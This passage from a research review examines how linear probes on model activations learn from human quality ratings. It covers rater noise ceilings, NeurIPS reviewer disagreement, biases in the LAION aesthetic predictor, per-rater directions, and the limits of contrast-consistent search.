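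The best heads of Qwen3-8B reached 0.709 on essays that answered a new question. The ceiling is about 0.93, so the raters' errors explain only a small part of the gap between 0.709 and 1. The comparison is approximate because Uto reconstructed some of the ASAP labels. Agreement on overall scores is similar in other essay collections. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports 0.745 for ASAP 2.0, an updated version of ASAP, and *ICLE++* (2026) reports 0.755 for its own essays.

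Reviewers of research papers agree much less. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out. The committees made different decisions on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

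The two committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. This is an estimate of the reliability of one committee's average, so the noise ceiling is about 0.76. According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, papers at the conference usually had four reviewers. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for one reviewer then gives

ρ = 0.575 / (4 − 3 × 0.575) = 0.25.

A probe that predicted the reviewers' shared verdict perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.5 with one reviewer's score.

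Estimates based on reviewers from the same committee tend to be higher, because those reviewers read one another's reviews before settling on a final score. Huang analysed 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and attributed 38–58% of the variation in scores to the papers. ICLR's public data contain only final scores, so the model attributes to the paper any agreement that reviewers reached through discussion. In the NeurIPS experiment, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees only from 0.575 to 0.586, and the committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

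For novelty and other creative qualities, agreement can be lower still. In the study that compared published research questions with ones written by GPT-5.5, the two experts agreed on 60% of the 50 pairs. They would have agreed on about 53% by chance, given how often each preferred the published question. *PVP* (2025), a dataset of ratings for how persuasive images are, reports an average Fleiss' kappa of −0.03, where 0 means chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa counts neighbouring scores as complete disagreement, which understates agreement, but regrouping the scores did not raise the average.

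### When the average is wrong

*PVP* attributes the disagreement to differences in what its raters value rather than to careless rating. Raters for *ICLE++* also disagreed in a way that more care would not have prevented. When an essay made its thesis obvious without stating it, some raters gave it high marks for clarity and others did not.

At NeurIPS, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs, who oversee the reviews, about papers on which two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. Some chairs described real differences over a contribution's value. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

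Averaging works badly when only a few raters notice a problem. The invented paper with the unfair comparison got three scores of 7 for rigour and one of 3. Under classical test theory, the 3 would count as an unusually large error, even though it came from the only rater who had read the appendix. If most other raters would also skip the appendix, adding more of them would move the average further from the paper's actual rigour.

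Uto warns that biases shared by all raters also make the ceiling misleading. Suppose 30% of the variation in each rater's scores reflects rigour, 20% reflects a shared liking for fashionable prose, and 50% is random error. If rigour and fashionable prose are unrelated, any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, and averaging over a huge panel removes almost all the random error. But the average scores would still correlate with rigour at only √(0.3/0.5) = 0.77. A probe could get closer to the ceiling by also learning the liking for fashionable prose.

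### Two groups with different standards

Now suppose the raters make no errors at all but belong to two groups. Group A scores a text with activation x as a · x, and group B scores it as b · x, where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. Assume also that activations vary equally in every direction. If a share p of the raters belongs to group A, the average score is

p(a · x) + (1 − p)(b · x) = (pa + (1 − p)b) · x.

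A probe trained on the averages therefore finds the direction c = pa + (1 − p)b. Its scores have a correlation of p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) with group A's and (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) with group B's.

| Share in A and B | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |
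| 90% and 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1 |

With an 80/20 split, the probe explains 94% of the variation in the larger group's scores and 6% of the variation in the smaller group's, so a fifth of the raters have much less than a fifth of the influence. Testing on held-out averages would not reveal this, because the probe predicts them perfectly.

If the raters are instead split equally between two groups, averaging can favour a paper that neither group ranked first. Suppose group A values care and group B values ambition. A careful but timid paper gets 9 from A and 3 from B, an ambitious but careless one gets 3 from A and 9 from B, and a third gets 6.5 from both. The averages are 6, 6 and 6.5, so a probe trained on them ranks the third paper first.

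If the two groups' scores correlate at s instead of 0, a probe trained on an equal mixture correlates with each group at √((1 + s)/2). For s = 0.5 this correlation is 0.87, so the average is a reasonable compromise when standards mostly overlap. For s = −0.5 it is only 0.5. If the groups have exactly opposite standards, every text gets the same average and the probe has nothing to learn, even though each group's scores follow a clear direction.

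Averaging also gives more weight to raters whose scores are more spread out. If the groups are equally large but A's scores are spread twice as widely as B's, the probe correlates at 0.89 with A and 0.45 with B. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same spread would make the two correlations equal.

Harshness is easier to deal with. If every rater scores every text, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally, and the direction stays the same. If raters score different texts, statistical models can estimate harshness and remove it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) use one such model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* to estimate the quality of each summary, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of getting a high score on each criterion. They caution that the variation these estimates don't explain may reflect disagreement between raters, a poor fit or structure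 the model leaves out.

Differences in harshness seem to explain little of the disagreement between conference reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 NeurIPS experiment with two committees. It splits the variance of reviewers' scores into 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and 1.27 for the rest, labelled subjective. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the 1.27 could be stable differences in standards, random error or any mixture of the two.

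### Telling different standards from noise

The average agreement between raters is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the raters form two equally large groups with perpendicular standards, and none of them makes errors. Two raters picked at random belong to the same group half the time, and their scores then correlate at 1. Otherwise their scores correlate at 0. The average correlation is 0.5, the same as for raters who share one standard and have a reliability of 0.5.

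| Quantity | One standard, reliability 0.5 | Two standards, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of the best shared direction with one rater | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the best direction for a rater's own group with that rater | 0.71 | 1 |
| Correlation between one rater's two scorings of the same texts | 0.5 | 1 |

If a probe was trained on averages, even its accuracy at predicting individual raters is the same in both cases. But nobody could predict a rater's scores any better in the first case, whereas a separate probe for each group would predict them perfectly in the second.

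If the same people had all rated many of the same texts, researchers could compute the correlation between each pair of raters. Some pairs would correlate near 1 and others near 0 if the raters used two standards, whereas every pair would correlate near 0.5 if they shared one. Many public essay datasets do not allow this check, because each essay has only two raters and the data don't identify them.

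Researchers can instead ask raters to score the same texts again some weeks later. Random errors will mostly differ between the two occasions, but a rater's standard should stay much the same. If different raters' scores correlate at 0.3 and the same rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, about 30% of the variation comes from judgements that raters share, 50% from stable differences between raters, and 20% from noise. A shared direction could then correlate with one rater's scores at no more than √0.3 = 0.55, whereas a direction for that rater alone could reach √0.8 = 0.89. If the repeat correlation were also 0.3, modelling raters separately would bring no benefit.

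The repeat correlation will be too high if raters remember their earlier scores, so the gap between sessions needs to be long. The correlation also cannot show whether the stable differences come from a few groups or from individual quirks.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

A direction trained on averaged ratings has helped determine an image generator's training data. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model that predicts answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann used the model to select images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images.

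The predictor takes as input an image's embedding, a vector computed by OpenAI's CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a public implementation, the predictor has five linear layers with no nonlinear function between them. Together these layers are equivalent to one linear function, w · x + b, so the predictor is a linear probe on CLIP. Schuhmann also tried nonlinear networks, some of which had slightly lower errors, but he chose the linear one because its highly ranked images appealed to him most.

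About 600 million images with English captions had a predicted score of 5 or more, and Stable Diffusion's developers used them to train the first version of the image generator. Only 625,000 images scored 6.5 or more. The predictor is still available, and NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic* documents a version for filtering training data.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the training ratings came from:

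| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mostly photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography competition site |
| SAC | 146,372, generated by AI | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730, from the web | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Random error is a minor problem for the photographs. Even if a single voter had a reliability of 0.1, the average of 210 votes would have a reliability of 0.96. Most images in the other two datasets have one rating, so their labels are much noisier, but random errors alone would not bias the direction.

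The mix of raters could tilt the direction. The training data contain one average score for each photograph, so one AI enthusiast's rating counts well over a hundred times as much as one vote on a photograph. The 50 most active raters in SAC supplied 87.4% of its ratings. If the three groups had perpendicular standards and spread their scores equally widely, a direction weighted by the number of images would correlate at 0.86 with the photographers, 0.50 with the SAC raters and 0.09 with the logo raters. Their tastes surely overlap in practice, so the imbalance is probably smaller. Schuhmann again relied on his own taste to decide how to weight the datasets.

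Averaging the photography votes also removed information. A photograph that half the voters love and half dislike can have the same average as one that everybody finds ordinary. The researchers who built AVA kept the full distribution of votes for each photograph and found that those with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional. Members also voted on how well a photograph suited a competition's theme, so scores from different competitions are not strictly comparable. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores.

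Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. In LAION's own data, captions of images above 6.5 mentioned women more often than expected and men less often.

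Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than general aesthetic quality. They connect its scores to the tastes of Western photographers, AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann himself. That is plausible, but their audit can't separate taste from other causes. About 60% of the training images came from a photography site, and a museum's photograph of a carved mask differs from a landscape painting in background, lighting and depth as well as in culture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that no earlier audit had separated the effect of an attribute from the composition of the image. It tests four scorers, including LAION's, by changing attributes within single images, and explains their behaviour as a preference for fidelity rather than a demographic one.

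To find out how much of the result comes from the choice of raters, researchers would need several groups of people to rate the same images. This comparison isn't possible with the training data, because the photographers, the SAC raters and the logo raters each scored a different set of images.

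## Separate directions for separate raters

Two people can disagree about whether a film is violent because one has a lower threshold for using the word, or about whether it is funny because one means slapstick and the other means dry satire. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig et al., 2022) calls the first subjectivity of degree and the second subjectivity of sense. One direction can serve people who differ only in threshold, because they still rank films in the same order. People who differ in sense rank films differently, so they need separate directions.

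Göpfert and colleagues tested this on a film recommender, a much simpler system than a language model. Their result is early, but it shows how the method works and where it can go wrong.

### Fitting a direction for "funny"

The recommender gives each user a vector u and each film a vector x, and adjusts them until u · x predicts the user's star rating of the film. Films that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors, even though the recommender has no information about their content.

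Some users also attach tags to films, such as "funny" or "thought-provoking". For each tag, Göpfert and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the film vectors, leaving the recommender unchanged. They call the resulting direction a concept activation vector, a term that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. Kim and colleagues found a direction for "stripes", for example, using pictures with and without stripes. Because the film vectors come only from ratings, Göpfert and colleagues expected to find good directions only for attributes that affect what people like.

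Suppose three films have violence levels of 2, 5 and 8. Ann tags the films at 5 and 8 as violent, while Ben tags only the film at 8. If researchers pool these labels and fit a logistic regression, the film at 5 is both a positive and a negative example. Göpfert and colleagues avoided this by comparing films only within one user's tags. Ann's tags imply that 5 and 8 are more violent than 2, and Ben's imply that 8 is more violent than 2 and 5, so the two no longer conflict. The fitted direction w minimises the sum of

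log(1 + e^(−w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)))

over all pairs in which the same user gave the tag to film i and not to film j, plus a penalty on large weights. Each user then gets a personal threshold along w, placed where it misclassifies the fewest of that user's tags.

For subjectivity of sense, they used a procedure much like k-means clustering:

1. Split the users into a fixed number of groups.
2. Fit a separate direction to each group's tags.
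3. Move each user to the group whose direction orders the most of that user's pairs correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

They started with one group and added more until the fit stopped improving noticeably. They did not fit a direction to each user, because most users apply too few tags.

### Tests on simulated users and film tags

Göpfert and colleagues first simulated 25,000 users and 10,000 films, so that they knew the true level of every attribute. One simulated tag had three unrelated senses, and each user adopted one. They then used MovieLens, a public collection with 20 million ratings and 465,000 tags. Since nobody knows which sense a MovieLens user had in mind, the researchers made artificial tags by merging real ones. For example, they replaced "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" with "monsters", which stood for only one of the three for each user.

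The scores below are the share of held-out pairs that a direction ordered correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Tags | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three senses | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Simulated, one sense | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MovieLens, four merged tags (average) | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MovieLens, four genres (average) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MovieLens, odd or even release year | 0.51 | 0.59 |

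The release year is a useful control because it has only one sense and should not depend on anyone's taste. Using several directions still raised its score by 0.09, a larger gain than for the genres. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that extra directions can improve accuracy by overfitting even if a tag has only one sense. The gain for the merged tags was twice as large, at 0.18, so the method probably finds different senses when they are as distinct as zombies and vampires. A gain of 0.05 for a tag like "thought-provoking" would be little evidence that the tag has more than one sense.

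The evidence for differences in threshold is weaker. Across 164 MovieLens tags, the within-user method scored 0.80 and pooled logistic regression 0.73, which Göpfert and colleagues take as a sign that users' thresholds vary. But the first score is the share of pairs put in the right order, while the second is the share of tags classified correctly. In the simulations with linear preferences, the within-user method had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the true order of the films and logistic regression had 0.57, whether or not the simulated users had different thresholds. The within-user method's advantage can therefore come from something other than differences in threshold.

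They also simulated users who ask for "funnier" films. The recommender responded by adding a multiple of the "funny" direction to the user's vector, much as steering adds a vector to an activation. When a tag had several senses and preferences were nonlinear, the direction for the user's own sense of the tag gave better recommendations than one direction for everybody.

### Tests on direct comparisons

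Tags are an indirect measure, since a user may leave a funny film untagged for many reasons. SoftAttributes, a dataset by Balog and colleagues, contains direct comparisons. For each of 60 attributes, 100 raters sorted ten films they had seen by whether each had more of the attribute than an eleventh film, less of it, or about the same amount. Göpfert and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

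The first test used directions fitted to MovieLens tags. One direction per attribute scored 0.20 with the within-user method, while several per attribute scored 0.39. However, the test assigned each rater to the direction that best fitted that rater's comparisons, then scored that direction on the same comparisons.

Luck alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose a rater places four films above the eleventh, four below it and two level with it. A random ordering's agreement with this rater has a standard deviation of about 0.33. The better of two unrelated orderings would then score about 0.19 higher than one chosen at random, which is the gain Göpfert and colleagues found using an average of 2.4 directions. Directions for the same attribute are probably similar, which leaves less room for luck. Researchers could remove the problem by using five films to assign each rater a direction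 and the other films to score it.

Directions trained on the SoftAttributes comparisons did much better. On raters left out of the training, using one direction per attribute scored 0.52, and using about four scored 0.67. If Göpfert and colleagues assigned these raters to directions in the same way, luck may explain part of this gain too. The 0.52 does not depend on assignment, and it shows that people share much of their understanding of words like "scary" and "predictable".

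### Options for a language model

A recommender's vectors come from people's ratings, so it would be surprising if they did not reflect differences in taste. A language model's activations come from predicting text, and it is less clear that they contain a direction for each person's standard. Researchers who want to look for such directions have four main options, where h is the activation of a text:

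- **A separate probe for each rater**, w_r · h + b_r. This can represent any linear standard, but it learns only from that rater's labels.
- **A shared direction with an offset for each rater**, w · h + b_r. This can represent harsh and generous raters, but every rater must rank the texts in the same order.
- **A direction for each group of raters**, w_g · h + b_r. This allows a few different standards and pools the labels within each group.
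- **A probe for the distribution of labels**, which predicts the share of raters who would choose each score. Researchers don't need to know who gave which label, but the probe can't predict what a particular rater would say.

A compromise between one shared direction and fully separate ones is to give each rater the direction w + d_r, where w is shared and d_r is specific to that rater. A penalty on d_r keeps raters with few labels close to the shared direction. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that this kind of partial pooling worked best in an early study by Cohn and Specia. It also describes neural versions in which raters share most of a network and each has a separate output layer.

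### How many labels each option needs

A simple model gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that researchers reduce the activations to d dimensions, which all vary equally and independently. To estimate a direction, they average the activations of N labelled texts, weighted by score. If a perfect estimate would explain a share s of the variation in one rater's scores, the estimated direction correlates with those scores at about

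√(s / (1 + d/(sN))).

Take again the raters whose scores are 30% shared judgement, 50% stable differences and 20% noise. Suppose also that there are 100 raters in four equal groups, and that half of the stable differences are differences between the groups. Then s is 0.3 for a shared direction, 0.55 for a group's direction and 0.8 for a rater's own. With d = 100, the correlations are:

| Labels per rater | Separate probes | Group directions | Shared direction |
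|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

With 20 labels per rater, a separate probe mostly fits noise and predicts its own rater's judgements less accurately than the shared direction does. It needs more than 0.75d labels to outperform a perfectly estimated shared direction, where d is the number of dimensions the probe uses. That threshold is 75 labels for the 100 dimensions here, but about 3,100 for all 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers therefore almost always need to reduce the number of dimensions first, even though this may discard the ones on which raters differ.

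The figures for groups are optimistic because they depend on every rater being in the right group. With only 20 labels per rater, many raters would be assigned to the wrong one. Offsets need far fewer labels. In this example, 20 labels are enough to estimate a rater's harshness to within about 0.2 standard deviations.

A probe for the distribution of ratings needs many raters per text rather than many texts per rater, because the spread of three ratings is a very noisy measure of how much people disagree. Suppose ratings for each text are normally distributed, and their true variance has a standard deviation across texts of half its mean. A perfect predictor of the true variance would correlate at only 0.41 with the variance of three ratings, and at 0.69 with the variance of ten.

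Existing datasets rarely have enough labels per rater. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes this as a key limitation of all the methods it covers for modelling individual raters. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels, 82 raters labelled between 3 and 4,800 comments each. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines whether existing methods are worse at predicting people who label few items or differ from other raters. The table suggests that they would be, at least for people who label few items.

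### Comparisons of these options

The comparisons so far have mostly trained whole language models rather than probes on frozen activations, and have studied sentiment, emotion or hate speech rather than quality. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Majority Voting*) grouped raters by how often they agreed with one another and trained a classifier for each group. On 11 of 15 datasets, the combined vote of these classifiers scored higher than that of classifiers trained on individual raters. The researchers partly attribute this to uneven labelling. In their Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, one of the 11 raters supplied 46% of the annotations and another only 4%.

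The group classifiers also beat a classifier trained on majority votes on 11 of the 15 datasets, but some of these wins are weak evidence that grouping helps, because the majority-vote classifier probably failed to train. On the Nigerian Pidgin data, it had a macro-F1 of 23.5, while always answering "negative", the most common label, would score about 23.7. On the Mozambican Portuguese and English hate-speech data, it scored 26.5 and 47.4, almost exactly what always giving the most common label would score.

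Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the majority label. That tests whether grouping helps predict the majority, but not whether it preserves any individual rater's standard.

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested whether models of individual raters can identify texts that people will disagree about. Four raters had marked which human values, such as achievement or security, lay behind each argument in a collection. The researchers predicted each rater's labels and counted an argument as subjective if the predictions differed. They compared this with models trained directly to predict whether the raters disagreed:

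| Method | F1 for finding disagreement |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each rater | 0.36 |
| A shared model with an output layer for each rater | 0.25 |
| One model that takes the rater's ID as input | 0.32 |
| Direct prediction, BERT | 0.70 |
| Direct prediction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

Errors add up when researchers infer disagreement from separate predictions for each rater. Suppose four raters agree on a yes-or-no label, and each rater's model is independently right 90% of the time. The four predictions will all match only 66% of the time, so the raters will appear to disagree in the other 34% of cases.

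But the real gap is probably smaller than the one in the table. To train the direct models, the researchers balanced the data by paraphrasing examples of the rarer class, which they couldn't do for the rater models. The rater models also had a precision of 0.31 to 0.40, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. The balance of the test items may have differed, since it is hard to see why the rater models would do that much worse than chance on the same items.

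Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) also predicted individual raters' judgements as a step towards predicting how much the raters disagreed, in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, their entry in an earlier competition on disagreement. Their method did poorly on datasets where raters held distinct opinions, which is where separate models should be most useful.

### Whether language models predict disagreement

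If a language model already represents how much people would disagree about a text, researchers could train a probe to predict the disagreement without modelling each rater. Most recent evidence concerns what models write rather than their activations.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what proportion of people would give a text a certain label. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems with one checkable answer, such as maths problems. The models had from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the texts came from datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

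On texts that raters disagreed on, the reasoning-trained models gave the more accurate proportion in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step did help, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. In the 40 examples that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning-trained models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds.

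A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the reasoning-trained models may have given more extreme answers, while answers near 50% score better on this measure. On the texts that split the raters, between a third and half of the raters were in the minority, so always answering "50%" would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, every type of model did worse than that on every dataset, with errors of 19 to 29 points.

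Ni and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of the labels on randomly chosen texts. Helpfulness is the closest of their topics to quality, and its correlations were weak. The best language model reached 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.46 for hate speech. DeBERTa, a small model that they fine-tuned on thousands of labelled texts, reached 0.02 for helpfulness and 0.55 for hate speech. Perhaps disagreement about helpfulness depends more on the raters than on the text, in which case a probe on the text's activation could not predict it well either.

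*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40 answers per text from each of four models and compared the spread of answers with the spread of human labels. For 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, the two spreads correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24, while a small model fine-tuned on GoEmotions reached 0.47. The paper describes drawing the comments from all of GoEmotions, most of which was training data for the small model, so that model may have learned many of their labels directly.

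*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that, in content moderation, larger models were more confident than smaller ones and diverged more from human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes related work in which models' label distributions partly matched human disagreement, though the match varied by model.

The activations could still contain a better signal. But length could also confound a disagreement probe. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of texts from political science studies, and only length significantly predicted disagreement among their student raters.

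Predicting the spread of scores also leaves out how people disagree. Scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9 suggest two opposing camps, whereas scores of 1, 4, 6 and 9 are still widely spread, though less so, and suggest no obvious camps. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) therefore treats the variance of ratings and the opposition between stances as separate things to predict.

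### Directions for viewpoints

Several studies have fitted directions to a shared viewpoint or a user's style, both of which are easier to label than one person's standard of quality. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes for political ideology to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and the best probe was 90% accurate. Steering a quarter of the heads moved the model's answers to a political questionnaire towards the target ideology for all 11 wordings of the prompt. In languages other than English, however, the model more often failed to give a valid answer. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites other probing work that found roughly linear directions for political perspective.

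These results make it more plausible that a model can represent the standards of different groups. But political camps have well-known positions and a large vocabulary of their own, and they appear often in training text. Reviewers who value care over ambition have no comparable label, so a model is less likely to have learned to represent them as a group.

Personalised steering aims to make a model write in a way that suits a particular person. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) builds steering vectors from user profiles, and *FleetPilot* (2026) combines activation steering with text about the user in the prompt. However, a person's writing is a poor guide to how they judge other people's work, since a reviewer who writes plainly may still give high marks to ornate papers.

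A direct test for quality would need a few dozen people to score the same several hundred essays or papers, and to score some of them twice so that researchers could estimate each person's noise ceiling. Researchers could fit shared, group and individual directions to part of each person's scores and compare how well they predict the rest. If the individual directions predicted no better than the shared one, either the model's activations lack the features on which these people differ, or several hundred labels are too few to find them.

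## Finding a direction without human labels

Raters make mistakes, differ in their standards and rarely label enough texts to fit a separate direction for each rater. Some methods avoid these problems by using logical relations between verdicts instead of ratings. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and two essays can't each be better than the other.

### Contrast-consistent search

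Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from a set of yes-or-no questions without answers:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and save the activation at the last token of each. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is true and x⁻ is false, but the method does not use this information.
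2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the main difference between the two groups would be their last word.
3. Fit a linear probe p that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket penalises inconsistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

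Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS.

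The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the result for whichever option scored better. They also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ vary most. It reached 70.1% without the loss, so most of the success probably came from the contrast pairs.

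### Why other features pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for all others, and suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The bracket is then h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe has zero loss even though it only detects whether a question mentions an animal.

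The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can compute it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. CCS and PCA then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. When they instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly.

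Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction in the first experiment may track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in the sentence about Alice, rather than Alice's opinion. Either way, the methods found the most prominent feature instead of the one the researchers wanted.

Stricter consistency conditions might exclude the "Banana" feature, but they would not exclude opinions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would be useful to a model trained on internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Similarly, consistency can't distinguish a model's own verdict from its prediction of what reviewers would say, because both can be equally consistent.

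Later work has not solved this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on data with competing features. One dataset had political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and most methods found the leaning even when the prompt specified correctness. Toxicity similarly dominated other features in comments from a news site. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

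Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the claims intermediate scores and the solutions extreme ones, but none of those tested did this reliably. In CCS, 0.5 and 0.5 has the highest loss of any consistent pair of scores, so training pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 even for two essays that readers would rank equally.

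### Consistency conditions for "better"

Researchers can apply the same idea to evaluation by replacing a statement and its negation with "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which should have opposite verdicts. Preferences should also be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Suppose essay A is 900 words long and chatty, B is 600 words and fairly formal, and C is 300 words and very formal. Three of five readers rank them A, C, B, and the other two rank them B, C, A. An expert thinks B is the best and C the worst.

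| Property | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | A | B | A | A, B, C |
| More formal | B | C | C | C, B, A |
| Preferred by most readers | A | C | A | A, C, B |
| Better, in the expert's view | B | B | A | B, A, C |

All four properties meet both conditions. Swapping two essays reverses the verdict, and the three verdicts in each row form a ranking. Ten essays form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to pick a winner for every pair. Transitivity excludes all but about one in ten million of these, but the 3.6 million that remain are all the possible rankings of the ten essays, including rankings by length and by formality.

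"Worse" also meets the conditions, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking. For truth, Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could identify which end of the direction represents "true", because "X and Y" is true less often than X or Y alone. Comparisons have no such asymmetry, so the researcher has to choose which end represents "better".

If researchers run each essay through the model separately and compare the essays along a direction w, the conditions do not narrow the search, because every direction meets them, even a random one. The probability that A beats B is σ(w · (h_A − h_B)). Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, swapping the essays always gives the opposite verdict, and the scores w · h always produce a ranking. Only the confidence term would favour one direction over another, and it favours directions along which the essays differ most, such as topic or length.

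The conditions are more useful when the model reads both essays in one prompt. A probe that always favours the first essay would classify both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and so fail the consistency condition. That condition can therefore reveal a bias towards one position, but not towards a property of the essays.

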